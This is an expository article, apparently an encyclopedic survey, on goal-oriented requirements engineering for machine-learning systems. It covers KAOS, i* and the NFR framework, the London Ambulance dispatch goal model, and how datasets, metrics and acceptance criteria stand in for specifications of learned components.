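# Goal-oriented requirements engineering for machine-learning systems

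## Goals, requirements and learned components

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that finds out, records and checks what a system should achieve in its surroundings. Goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE) is a family of methods that do this using an explicit model of goals. A goal is a statement of something that the whole system, including people and devices, should bring about or maintain, such as an ambulance reaching a patient in time. Analysts break each goal into smaller ones until each remaining goal can be assigned to one person, device or program. The methods were developed in the early 1990s for software that programmers write line by line.

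Machine learning changes the last step because nobody writes the rules of a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. An analyst therefore cannot rely on a programmer to implement a duty in code. The duty has to be conveyed through a dataset, a numerical measure of success or some other indirect means. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, which found that requirements for such systems must also cover the training data, the data that arrive in operation and the behaviour of the model. It also cites a mapping of the literature by Villamizar and colleagues, which found that the usual techniques for eliciting, specifying and validating requirements transfer poorly to machine learning and that the evidence for the replacements is still weak.

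### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field much of its vocabulary in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They distinguish the machine, which a project will build, from the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project. A University of Waterloo course page, *Terminology*, still gives students their definitions. Zave later wrote that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

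A requirement (R) is a condition that stakeholders want to hold in the environment once the machine is running. A specification (S) states what the machine itself must do, in terms of what it can observe and control. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, treats a specification as a restricted form of requirement, one that gives an implementer enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A domain assumption (D) is a statement about the environment that the design relies on and the software cannot enforce. The three belong together in one relation:

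D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ ("entails") means that the statement on its right is true in every situation where all the statements on its left are true.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, works through a car whose software releases the handbrake for the driver.

- **R:** when the motor speeds up, the handbrake releases.
- **S:** when the variable `motor.Regime` has the value "up", the software sets `handBrakeCtrl` to "off".
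- **D:** `motor.Regime` is "up" exactly when the motor really is speeding up, and the handbrake releases exactly when `handBrakeCtrl` is "off".

The proof consists of replacing each of the two variables in S with the physical event that D pairs it with, which turns S into R. Without D, nothing follows about the brake, because S refers only to variables inside a computer. D covers the motor sensor and the brake actuator. The statements on the left must also be consistent with one another, because contradictory assumptions entail anything, which would make the proof worthless.

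The same reasoning applies one level up. The brake should release when the motor speeds up because the driver presumably wants to set off. This assumes further that the motor speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator, and that people press it only when they want to set off. But on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, and the brake then releases although nobody intends to drive. The software has met its specification and the proof is valid, but the first assumption is false. Van Lamsweerde mentions a possible real case, the Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. Its braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway, which is untrue when the tyres skim over water.

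Some domain assumptions are laws of nature. Others are expectations about people, such as the driver pressing the pedal in order to start, and an organisation can use training and procedures to make these more likely to hold. Stakeholders can weaken or renegotiate a requirement if it proves too expensive, but they can't do the same with a description of how the world behaves.

### A goal model for ambulance dispatch

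KAOS is a GORE method with formal semantics for goals, and its users build arguments of the form D, S ⊨ R level by level. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, applied it to the computer-aided dispatch system of the London Ambulance Service, which suffered two major failures in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the goals from the report of the official inquiry. A small part of their model, in plain words, looks like this:

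- The service resolves the incident
  - Someone reports the incident
  - An ambulance intervenes at the scene
    - The service mobilises a suitable ambulance
      - The service files the incident
      - The service allocates an ambulance
      - The allocated ambulance is mobilised
    - The mobilised ambulance arrives and intervenes
  - The intervention resolves the incident

Each indented group refines the goal above it into subgoals that, together with stated assumptions, are enough to satisfy that goal. All the groups in the list are AND-refinements, so the parent goal follows only if every subgoal in the group holds.

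The goal in the middle, which KAOS users would write as Achieve[AmbulanceMobilization], has numbers attached. For every call that the service has responded to, it should mobilise an ambulance able to reach the scene within 11 minutes, and it should do so in less than 3 minutes. An ambulance counts as mobilised when it has a crew and its destination is the place of the incident. Slightly abbreviated, the formal version is:

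Responded(call) ∧ About(call, inc) ⇒ ◊≤3m ∃a: Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ •[Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11]

The arrow ⇒ is an implication that holds at every moment. The diamond means "at some moment within the next 3 minutes", ∃a means "there is an ambulance a", and the dot means "in the moment just before". TimeDist is the driving time, in minutes, between the ambulance and the incident. A second goal covers the journey:

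Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 ⇒ ◊≤11m Intervention(a, inc)

Together, they give at most 3 + 11 = 14 minutes between the call and the ambulance's intervention. Every formal refinement carries a similar proof obligation to show that the subgoals together entail the parent goal.

An OR-refinement records alternative ways to satisfy a goal, any one of which is enough. For example, London's original ambulance system split the city into divisions and sent an ambulance from the division where the incident occurred. The system that failed in 1992 allocated ambulances across the whole city, so crews could find themselves in unfamiliar territory. The redesigned system went back to divisions. Both policies satisfy the goal of allocating an ambulance, and a model that includes both keeps a record of the option the designers rejected.

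KAOS also classifies goals by their pattern over time. An Achieve goal, such as mobilisation, has the form C ⇒ ◊T, meaning that whenever condition C holds, the target T must hold sooner or later, or by a deadline. A Maintain goal has the form C ⇒ T, so T must hold whenever C does. One example is the goal that recorded ambulance locations match the real ones. A variant lets T lapse once a further condition becomes true. Cease and Avoid are the negative counterparts of Achieve and Maintain, and the London model includes a goal to avoid mobilising two ambulances for the same incident by mistake. The difference matters for testing because a single wrong moment violates a Maintain goal, while an Achieve goal with a deadline can't be violated until the deadline has passed.

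Refinement stops at goals that a single responsible party can take on. A responsible party is the person, device or program to which analysts assign a goal. (KAOS authors say "agent".) It must be able to satisfy the goal with what it can observe and control, a condition known as realizability. In London the assignments included these:

| Goal | Responsible party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Send the mobilisation order to the ambulance's station | Dispatching software | Duty of the software |
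| Carry the order to the station | Communication infrastructure | Domain assumption |
| Print the order | Station printer | Domain assumption |
| Supply accurate ambulance locations | Automatic vehicle location system | Domain assumption |
| Mobilise the ambulance named on the order | Ambulance crew | Domain assumption |
| Reach the scene within 11 minutes | Ambulance crew | Domain assumption |

Most of the rows are assumptions, and the software can do very little to make them true. During the failures of 1992, crews followed their established practice of taking different vehicles from the ones the computer had allocated. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a condition like this an obstacle and define the term formally. The original papers differ in how they use the word "requirement". In KAOS it means a goal assigned to the software, which is close to what Zave and Jackson call a specification.

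The last step down goes from goals to operations. Mobilising an ambulance is an operation in any dispatch service, and it changes the state from no ambulance being on its way to one being on its way. The goal adds constraints to this operation. If the dispatching software is responsible for mobilisation, it may mobilise only an available ambulance with TimeDist ≤ 11, and it must do so once a call has been waiting for 3 minutes. A programmer can work from these two conditions if the software can obtain TimeDist.

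Analysts seldom build a goal model strictly from the top down. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Guided Tour*, describes two questions that extend the model in both directions. Asking how the service will reach a goal yields subgoals, and asking why a technical detail is there yields the goal above it. The survey also gives two tests from earlier work by Yue. A specification is complete, relative to a set of goals, if every goal can be proved from the specification and the known properties of the domain. A requirement is pertinent if at least one of those proofs uses it, and a requirement that is not pertinent is a candidate for deletion.

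### KAOS, i* and the NFR framework

Three methods recur in work on goals, and analysts use each to answer a different question. They use KAOS to work out why the system needs something and how it will get it. The method goes back to "Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition" by Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas (1993), and its AND/OR graphs come from older artificial-intelligence research on breaking problems into parts.

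In his 2004 keynote, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, van Lamsweerde reported about 20 industrial KAOS projects at CEDITI, a spin-off of his university, in fields from air traffic control to newspaper publishing. Seven of the models contained between 56 and 640 goals each. Most projects involved no formal analysis, but their analysts still used the formal refinement patterns informally to find goals they had missed. Van Lamsweerde is an inventor of KAOS, and the success he describes is mainly that customers found the resulting documents better than any they had seen before. The projects do show that people can use KAOS on real systems without writing temporal logic.

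The i* framework models how actors depend on one another. Eric Yu developed it at the University of Toronto and, according to the university's project page, first proposed it in his 1995 doctoral dissertation. The name stands for "distributed intentionality". Yu explains in *Social Modeling and i\** that one actor may depend on another to make something true (a goal dependency), to carry out an activity in a prescribed way (a task dependency), to supply a thing or information (a resource dependency), or to provide a quality such as speed or reliability (a softgoal dependency). An actor who depends on another gains an opportunity but also becomes vulnerable, because the other may not deliver.

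Yu's standard example is scheduling a meeting. In *Towards Modelling and Reasoning Support for Early-Phase Requirements Engineering*, the initiator of the meeting first collects everyone's free dates by hand, then introduces a program to do it. The initiator now depends on the program to find a date but still depends on the participants to attend. The initiator keeps asking the important participants for assurance because the initiator, not the program, has something to lose if they stay away. A data-flow diagram would put the program at the center and omit the initiator's dependence on the participants and stake in their attendance.

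The NFR framework deals with non-functional requirements, which describe how well a system does what it does. It also comes from Toronto, from work that Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon published in 1992. In *Using Quality Requirements to Systematically Develop Quality Software*, Chung, Nixon and Yu (1994) describe its central idea of treating qualities like accuracy, security and performance as goals that developers pursue throughout development. These are usually softgoals, which a system satisfies to a degree and which often have to give way to other goals. Smooth braking, for example, is a softgoal, and an emergency stop works against it. Analysts mark which design choices help or hurt a softgoal and ask whether the result is good enough, which the literature calls "satisficing", rather than trying to prove that the system satisfies it.

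The three approaches overlap. Yu adopted softgoals from the NFR framework for i*, and KAOS analysts use quality goals to choose between alternative refinements. In the ambulance case, a KAOS model would show how arrival within 14 minutes follows from the duties of software and crews. An i* model would show what the control room could lose if crews do not report their status, and an NFR analysis would weigh allocation speed against, say, a fair distribution of work among the crews.

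### A learned travel-time predictor

In the London model, the dispatching software needs TimeDist, but it has to estimate this value because it cannot observe how long a journey will take before the journey begins. A conventional program might divide the distance on a map by a typical speed from a table, and an engineer could read the table and dispute an entry.

Suppose instead that the service installs a learned predictor, a hypothetical component that the London system did not have. For each available ambulance, it predicts the driving time T̂ in minutes from the ambulance's location, the incident's location, the hour and the weather. The software then sends the ambulance with the smallest T̂, provided that T̂ is at most 11. The higher-level goals do not change.

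The argument from specification to goal now also needs a statement in D that T̂ ≤ 11 exactly when TimeDist ≤ 11. This statement has the same role as the assumption that `motor.Regime` is "up" exactly when the motor speeds up. If ambulance A has a predicted time of 9 minutes but would take 13, and ambulance B has a predicted time of 10 and would take 10, the software sends A, as specified. The goal then fails even though B was free and would have arrived in time. Overestimates also do harm. If the predictor puts every nearby ambulance at 12 minutes, the software finds no candidate and mobilises no ambulance.

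Real designs have the same structure. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents a KAOS model for a car that should brake at pedestrian crossings. A learned perception component is responsible for always detecting the crossing, and a hand-written controller is responsible for braking when the crossing is detected. The KAOS model lists the visibility of the crossing as a domain property.

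An engineer can defend the assumption about the motor sensor by explaining how the sensor works, but the reasons to trust a predictor come from how developers trained and tested it. Describing that training and testing requires four terms.

**Training data** are the examples from which a component learns. For the predictor, they would be past journeys, each with its inputs and the minutes it took, known as the label. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. Knauss (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, points out that assumptions about the operating context often stay implicit in the selection of the dataset. If all the journeys date from before a bridge closed, the design assumes an open bridge, and this assumption may not appear in any document. In 1992 some London crews did not press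 their status buttons, or pressed them in the wrong order. A predictor trained on arrival times from such button presses would learn the wrong times. Its estimates would therefore depend on how crews used the buttons, which no one had to consider when the estimates came from a table of speeds.

A **loss function** is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. A common choice for a predictor is the mean squared error over n journeys:

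L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (T̂θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for the inputs of journey i and yᵢ for the minutes it took. Suppose the model predicts 6 minutes for a journey that takes 8, and 10 minutes for another that takes 12. Each error adds (−2)² = 4 to the sum. The first is harmless to the ambulance goal, but the second is a failure because that journey exceeds the 11-minute limit.

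An **evaluation metric** is the number people use to judge the trained component, normally on examples kept out of training. It can differ from the loss. For the predictor, developers could report the average error in minutes, or the share of journeys predicted to take 11 minutes or less that actually did. The second figure is much closer to the goal. Either one can look good overall while the errors are concentrated in one part of the city.

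In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, a **reward** is a numerical score for the program. The predictor does not need one. In a more ambitious design, a program might learn the allocation decisions themselves, with a reward of 1 for each ambulance that arrives in time. The aim of training would then be to find the way of allocating ambulances with the highest expected total reward. Sending the nearest ambulance now may leave its district without one for the next caller. T̂ leaves out this effect, but the total reward can reflect it because it covers many calls.

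A loss, a metric or a reward becomes a proxy objective when developers optimise it in place of the goal it stands for. Even with a well-chosen proxy, the dispatch argument relies on the assumption that "T̂ ≤ 11 exactly when TimeDist ≤ 11", which will be true of most journeys at best, and the relation D, S ⊨ R does not allow for assumptions that are only usually true. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, S is often underspecified because the behaviour comes from data, and D is often implicit or only partly understood. Part of the problem predates learned components. Van Lamsweerde's 2004 keynote already listed, among the significant problems of several KAOS projects, the lack of a simple and precise way to reason about goals that a system can satisfy only in some percentage of cases.

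## What learned systems have in place of a specification

A specification serves two people. A programmer builds from it, and a reviewer later compares the finished program with it. For a learned component, no single document does both jobs. Developers train the component on a dataset by minimising a loss, and they judge it by a metric and sometimes by a written threshold. Some researchers regard the trained model itself as the specification. Any of these could take the place of S in the relation D, S ⊨ R. The hypothetical predictor of ambulance travel times shows what each would leave open:

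| Candidate for S | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset of past journeys | The driving time for each recorded journey | The driving time for all other journeys |
| Loss or metric, such as the mean squared error | Which of two models ranks higher | How good a model has to be, and which errors delay an ambulance |
| Trained model | A prediction for every possible journey | Whether the predictions are right |
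| Acceptance criterion, such as "of the journeys predicted to take at most 11 minutes, 95% do" | When the service may install the predictor | Which journeys make up the other 5%, and whether the rate will hold next year |

### Four candidates for S

The dataset comes closest to being what developers build from. Breck and colleagues compared training to compilation, with code and training data as the source and the trained model as the binary. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, quote the comparison and add that requirements for training data must be specified and validated, just as they must for code. One data scientist they interviewed had seen faulty datasets that arose because the client also used the data to monitor the people entering it, who typed in whatever suited the incentive system. The resulting model seemed to perform well during development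 but was useless once deployed.

Somebody also has to decide what the labels in a dataset mean. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a program that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 of them. The government body that had requested the work, the development team and the moderators passed the list of themes between them. When the list seemed nearly finished, the development team heard that it was not at all what the business side wanted. The team then adapted a taxonomy that federal agencies already used. The director of the requesting body thought this taxonomy was only the best one available and criticised it for using the administration's language instead of the citizens', but it still determined which categories the program would learn.

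Even with correct labels, a training process can produce models that score equally well on held-out examples but behave differently in use. Such a process is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020, and Bennaceur and colleagues list it among the threats to the reliability of deployed models.

Suppose developers test how often two travel-time predictors are right about whether a journey takes at most 11 minutes. They use 1,000 held-out journeys, 20 of which lead to the same outlying district. Predictor A is wrong about 20 journeys scattered across the city, and predictor B is wrong about the 20 journeys to the outlying district. Both are right 98% of the time, yet with B installed, the district can never rely on an ambulance. An engineer could find this difference by computing accuracy separately for each district. But if two predictors differ only in snow,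 and the dataset contains no journeys in snow, no calculation on the dataset will reveal the difference.

Which model ranks best depends on the metric the developers choose. In *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) went through the requirements of a phone app with three members of the team that built it. The app reminds people with type 2 diabetes to get up after sitting for too long. According to the project manager, a false reminder, sent to somebody already standing, annoys users and may make them lose interest in the app. A missed reminder goes unnoticed, although the user then moves less than they should. Users therefore needed high precision (the share of reminders that are justified), but the team had optimised the model for accuracy (the share of all classifications that are correct) and evaluated it on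 accuracy alone.

The two can disagree. In an invented example, the user has been sitting for too long at 300 of 1,000 moments. Model A sends 280 justified reminders and 60 false ones, and model B sends 210 justified reminders and 10 false ones.

- **Accuracy:** (280 + 640) / 1,000 = 92% for A, and (210 + 690) / 1,000 = 90% for B.
- **Precision:** 280 / 340 ≈ 82% for A, and 210 / 220 ≈ 95% for B.

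A team that chooses by accuracy would install A, which sends six times as many false reminders. Preferring precision also depends on a domain assumption that is not reflected in either metric: keeping users interested does more for their health than the missed reminders would have done.

Customers may also be unable to interpret the number they are asked to approve. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees gave the example of a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors, so a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. Another interviewee preferred lift, the factor by which a model beats random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population and a model finds them with a precision of 60%, its lift is 60 / 15 = 4. A customer who sees only the 60% could easily mistake a good model for a poor one.

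The third candidate is the trained model, proposed by the software engineering researcher Christian Kästner. In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) summarise his view that a model is a specification based on training data. The learned behaviour can therefore be wrong even if the learning algorithm works as intended, just as a flawless program can implement the wrong requirements. On this view, training a model is more like requirements engineering than programming, and testing the model means checking whether the specification is the right one, which requirements engineers call validation.

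Kästner's view explains why correct code offers so little reassurance, but a model is an awkward choice for S. It is complete, since it gives an output for every input, and in principle one could try to prove R from it. In practice it is opaque, and Vogelsang and Borg note that code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not carry over to it. Their interviewees also agreed that models need regular retraining, and each retraining would replace S and invalidate the proof. A model also can't deviate from itself, so a reviewer needs some other standard to call any of its outputs a mistake.

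An acceptance criterion can be that standard. Villamizar and colleagues also report Daniel Berry's proposal that the specification consists of the measures for evaluating the component, the criteria for acceptable values, and the contextual information that justifies those criteria and trade-offs. For the diabetes app, that information would include the project manager's reasoning about false and missed reminders. Of the four candidates, Berry's is the closest to what Zave and Jackson mean by a specification, because people can write it before training and the trained component can fail to meet it.

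An accuracy target supports a weaker conclusion than a conventional specification does. Even if the domain assumptions are true, knowing that 95% of predictions are right does not establish that the prediction for the next ambulance will be. For this reason, Vogelsang and Borg distinguish expected performance, which developers can check as soon as training ends, from desired performance in operation, which they can only state in advance and measure once the system is in use. They also cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which engineers complained that nobody can estimate or guarantee the achievable accuracy in advance. A threshold set at the start of a project may therefore be out of reach or needlessly low.

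Some teams therefore set the criterion in stages. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that defined "Layers of Done", each with its own metrics and acceptance criteria. The first layer was an interface that only imitated the model's output, so that the other programmers could start work. A later layer was the first model good enough to test a business hypothesis in real use.

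### The case against specifying learned components

One argument that the search for S is hopeless starts from the premise that developers train a component because nobody can write down the rule it should follow. For example, no programmer can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. On this argument, a specification of the component would have to be that rule, so without it there is nothing to compare the output with and nobody can verify the component. Breda, Valle and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, find the premise in papers by Rahimi and colleagues (2019) and Hu and colleagues (2020), who write of "hard-to-specify" concepts. Those papers also propose ways around the difficulty.

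People who cannot define a pedestrian can still recognise one in a photograph, so they can check a system's outputs case by case without a rule. Labelled test data depend on this ability. In the Brazilian project, experts looked at a sample of classified proposals and judged the results "still very far off", although nobody had defined a threshold for success. These checks work only as far as people agree in their judgements. In a hate-speech project on the same platform, the annotators disagreed so much that the team relabelled the entire dataset.

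Another reply is to place the requirement on the whole system. Bennaceur and colleagues do this for a self-braking car whose learned component has to detect pedestrians. They describe each traffic scene by a set of parameters θ, such as the weather and the pedestrian's size, direction and clothing. They run the car through the scene in a simulator and record what happens as a trace. The system fails if the trace violates the requirement R, for instance because the car did not brake for a pedestrian. This check does not require a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, because the pedestrian's position is already available from the simulator. They found failures with small child pedestrians, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. From the failures in extreme fog, they concluded that the domain assumptions needed a clearer limit.

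Such a search can miss failures because it covers only the scenes that its parameters can describe. A requirement on the car also doesn't set a target for the detector itself. Someone still has to work out how many missed pedestrians the braking controller can compensate for, and at what distance.

Hu and colleagues proposed a target for the detector itself, based on human performance. Researchers often ask that a vision component be robust to small changes in an image, but nobody had defined "small". As Breda and colleagues describe it, the proposal is to measure image changes with parameters and set limits on the changes the component must handle. Suppose people can still find the pedestrian in a photograph until its brightness drops to a quarter of the original. The requirement would then be that the detector must not get worse before that point either, which engineers can test and the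 public can understand.

Human performance is a less useful benchmark where people are poor at the task. Ambulance dispatchers may misjudge the same journeys as a predictor, and a predictor that only equals them could still miss the 14-minute goal. There is also no human benchmark for tasks that people never do.

Developers can also specify part of the behaviour without knowing the rest. For example, Vogelsang and Borg note that characteristics such as religion must not influence who gets a job. A requirements engineer can list these characteristics in advance, and a data scientist can then remove them from the training data or inspect which features the model relies on. Another of their interviewees, who worked in finance, constrained models so that the relation between inputs and outputs remained visible. Customers usually preferred the constrained models even though their predictions were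 worse.

These replies refute the claim that there is nothing to check, but not the narrower claim that nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian detector by itself. An argument for D, S ⊨ R then has to rely on an incomplete S, and the missing parts become assumptions about the data and the model.

### What teams write down

Vogelsang and Borg concluded in 2019 that the people who build models write most of what serves as the models' specification. They interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. The interviewees chose the loss functions, prepared the data and handled quality assurance themselves, and one regarded predictive power as a functional requirement. The sample is too small to represent the profession, and Vogelsang and Borg presented the study as a first step. They called for requirements engineers who understand performance measures well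 enough to translate between customers and data scientists.

*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), a later international survey with more participants, had similar results. It found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work. The most common format for documenting requirements was the interactive notebook, a file that mixes code, results and comments. A notebook can record precisely how someone computed a metric, but stakeholders are unlikely to look there for the reason behind it. Respondents also struggled with customers' expectations and with aligning requirements and data, and they complained of unclear goals and customers who took little part.

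Ferreira and colleagues have studied unwritten requirements most closely. They collected all 43 documents the classifier team had produced over 15 months, including issues, code commits, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes. From these they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, and then interviewed six participants. They used a lenient test, counting a requirement or criterion as written down if an issue or a meeting note stated it explicitly.

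| Kind of item | Reconstructed | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | 21 | 13 |
| Non-functional requirements | 12 | 6 |
| Acceptance criteria (when the team accepts an output) | 23 | 13 |
| Evaluation criteria (how people assess the solution) | 22 | 6 |
| Success criteria (what makes the project worthwhile) | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The share drops to zero for the items closest to the stakeholders' goals. Technical staff were the first to record every functional and non-functional requirement in the documents, although documents from the government might have shown otherwise. One domain expert expected a high hit rate but admitted that nobody had defined what counted as high.

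Many requirements appeared only once people had something to react to. The product team expected three categories with their scores and received one category with three scores. The model had run on graphics processors in the laboratory, and then the team learned that the production servers had none. In a related climate policy project, a ministry liked the themes a commercial model had produced, and that output became the minimum the team's own models had to match. The developers thus had an example as their specification, with no statement of what made it good.

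The first author worked on the team as an engineer and conducted the interviews, so colleagues may have tailored their answers. The counts are more dependable than recollections because they come from documents that people wrote for their work before anybody knew how the project would turn out. However, the study covers only one project, and the authors found no evidence that the final classifier went into production.

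A team that does write a quality requirement must also say which part of the system it applies to. Habibullah (2023) points out in *Understanding and Managing Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* that the requirement may concern the training data, the learning algorithm, the model, the model's results or the surrounding system. Some familiar qualities also change meaning. For instance, it is unclear what maintainability means when a change in behaviour requires new data. Retrainability is a quality that ordinary software doesn't need.

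Some of the missing information may exist in documents that nobody treats as requirements. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), by Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, examines how much of the content in model cards and datasheets (standard descriptions of models and datasets) is relevant to requirements. It also tries to restate that content in established requirements templates. But developers can write these documents after training, and a description of what a model does doesn't show that anyone wanted that behavior.

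Research on requirements engineering for machine learning has grown faster than research on specification itself. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2022) sorted 163 papers by topic and placed only nine under eliciting and specifying requirements, against 38 under quality, security, ethics and assessment. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems*, Martins, Campos and colleagues (2025) examined nine reviews published between 2019 and 2023. They concluded that non-functional requirements, collaboration between stakeholders and research in industrial settings remain the main difficulties. Their search dates from October 2023, before most work on language models and AI agents. Some studies now address requirements for AI agents specifically, such as *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026).

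Papers in this field often open with a failure rate, and the rates conflict. Martins and colleagues repeat the figure that 87% of machine-learning projects never reach production, while Villamizar and colleagues cite Gartner, a market research firm, as finding that 53% reach it. Neither figure measures how many failures better requirements would have prevented.

### PerSpecML

PerSpecML is a method for writing down more of these matters, and its developers have tried it out repeatedly. It grew out of *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, in which Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes compiled 45 concerns from the literature and their own industrial projects. They showed the list to eight professionals, who recognised the concerns as relevant but had not been explicitly aware of many of them.

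The 2023 version has 59 concerns in five groups, called perspectives: system objectives, user experience, infrastructure, model and data. A requirements engineer goes through them in this order with the people each concern affects. They decide whether a concern applies, answer the template's questions about it, and rate it as desirable, important or essential. The concerns include "forcefulness", which is how strongly the system pushes a user to follow a prediction, and the need for a "golden dataset" that a domain expert has approved. A diagram shows how concerns affect one another. For example, users' need for explanations limits the choice of algorithm. The template marks concerns that a team can settle only by experiment, so that early answers are not mistaken for final ones.

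PerSpecML's objectives perspective resembles a goal model in covering goals of the organisation, the system, the users and the model, but it does not require a refinement argument. A team can complete the entries by writing "increase revenue by 5%" under one heading and "precision of at least 90%" under another. A KAOS analyst would also have to state which further assumptions make the precision goal sufficient for the revenue goal.

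Villamizar and colleagues evaluated successive versions in three settings. Participants in the courses rated statements about the method from 1 to 4.

| Setting | Participants | Task | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and company courses | 53 professionals at the logistics firm Loggi and 15 graduate students | Specify a program that classifies bank customers as good or bad payers | Average of 3.7 for usefulness and 3.1 for ease of use |
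| Two finished projects for oil refineries | 6 practitioners who had worked on them | Discuss specifications written afterwards | Mostly full agreement, but two had reservations about usefulness |
| Two new projects at the retailer Americanas | 11 novices and 3 experienced practitioners | Specify a product classifier and a recommender from scratch | 12 of 14 fully agreed that it was easy to use, and 13 that it was useful |

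The best evidence that PerSpecML helps comes from specific concerns that teams had at first missed without it. A data scientist on one of the refinery projects said that his team had considered forcefulness only late, during validation, and that PerSpecML would have raised it at the start. At Americanas, two experienced practitioners thought the method covered more than the ML canvas, the one-page form they had been using, but one was still unsure whether the resulting specifications were clear enough.

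Romao and colleagues, who include one of PerSpecML's authors, applied PerSpecML in 2025 to a six-month project with the Brazilian security company EXA. They combined it with agile planning to build tools that recognise scam messages, dangerous web addresses and screenshots of scam conversations. The system is now in production. Ten members of the team filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed the project lead and the client's business owner. Most of them found the specification phase useful for aligning expectations. Several also found it long, and it needed an experienced facilitator and an engaged client. Most complaints that the approach was hard to learn or apply came from two junior developers. The team reopened the specification less often than planned, which risked turning it into a "dead document".

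All these trials record participants' opinions of the method. None compares a team that used PerSpecML with a similar team that did not, and none counts the defects or failed goals it prevented. In the EXA project, the first author facilitated the PerSpecML workshop, so some of the benefit may have come from the facilitation rather than the method. The evidence supports using PerSpecML as a checklist to avoid omissions, but it is still unknown whether a system specified with it serves its stakeholders better.

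### Goal models in industry

Goal models are more common in research papers than in accounts of industrial work. Breda and colleagues searched five databases in December 2025 and selected 23 studies on specifying requirements for machine-learning systems. Nineteen of these proposed or extended an approach. Five studies started from GORE combined with i*, the most common starting point. One of the five introduced GR4ML, a framework for connecting business goals to learning tasks. Three studies extended diagrams from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation for drawing a program's structure and behaviour.

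These are counts of publications, so they are weak evidence of use. Only five of the 23 studies involved collaboration between universities and industry. Two approaches came with a software tool, and both tools help to specify datasets, not goals. GORE's industrial record before it was applied to machine learning is also modest. Van Lamsweerde reported roughly 20 KAOS projects in 2004, and they came from a spin-off of his own university.

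In the practice described above, teams keep requirements in notebooks, issue trackers, meeting notes and the ML canvas. Pei and colleagues list KAOS, i* and the NFR framework among proven practices and consider them well suited to current industrial applications, but this does not establish that many companies use them. They also mention a study in which Sothilingam and colleagues used i* to examine how three organisations put together their machine-learning teams, which shows that researchers can apply i* to real projects.

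The notation may be part of the explanation. Ahmad and colleagues write that GRL, a goal-oriented requirements language, is hard to learn for people who are not software engineers. Their general framework for eliciting and modelling the requirements of AI systems uses symbols designed to be easy to understand, in a collaboration tool that developers already use. They tried both on the diabetes app as a case study. Data scientists now do much of the requirements work, and many have backgrounds outside software engineering. The three experienced practitioners at Americanas had trained in linguistics, electrical engineering and computer science. A method that depends on one notation will exclude some of the people who choose the metric, unless somebody translates for them.

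### Gaps in current practice

The gaps below are in order of how much damage each does to an argument that a learned system meets its stakeholders' goals.

1. **Teams do not say what success is.** In the Brazilian project, none of the 17 success criteria was in writing. The electoral calendar held up the deployment of a version that the team considered ready, but nobody had ever measured its readiness. Without an agreed R, there is nothing for S to satisfy.
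2. **The metric is not derived from the goal.** The developers of the diabetes app trained for accuracy although users needed precision. Ahmad and colleagues discovered the mismatch only when they went through the requirements late in development.
3. **Nobody asks who bears the errors.** Vogelsang and Borg called for requirements on discrimination in 2019. Seven years later, Ferreira and colleagues looked for the topic in all six of their interviews and found no substantive discussion of whether the classifier worked equally well for different groups of citizens.
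4. **Teams lose track of the data.** A data engineer on the same project said that the way the team had worked left the training data untraceable. If the dataset is part of S, the team can no longer say which specification its model came from.
5. **There is little evidence that any method helps.** The trials of PerSpecML measured opinions. By the ratings of Martins and colleagues, five of the nine reviews they examined did not assess the quality of the studies they summarised.
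6. **Nobody can predict the effort.** The business owner in the EXA project called unpredictability the one pain that he had never seen any approach solve. This makes it hard to promise a threshold by a date, even when everyone agrees on the threshold.

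## From a stakeholder's goal to a learning task and its data

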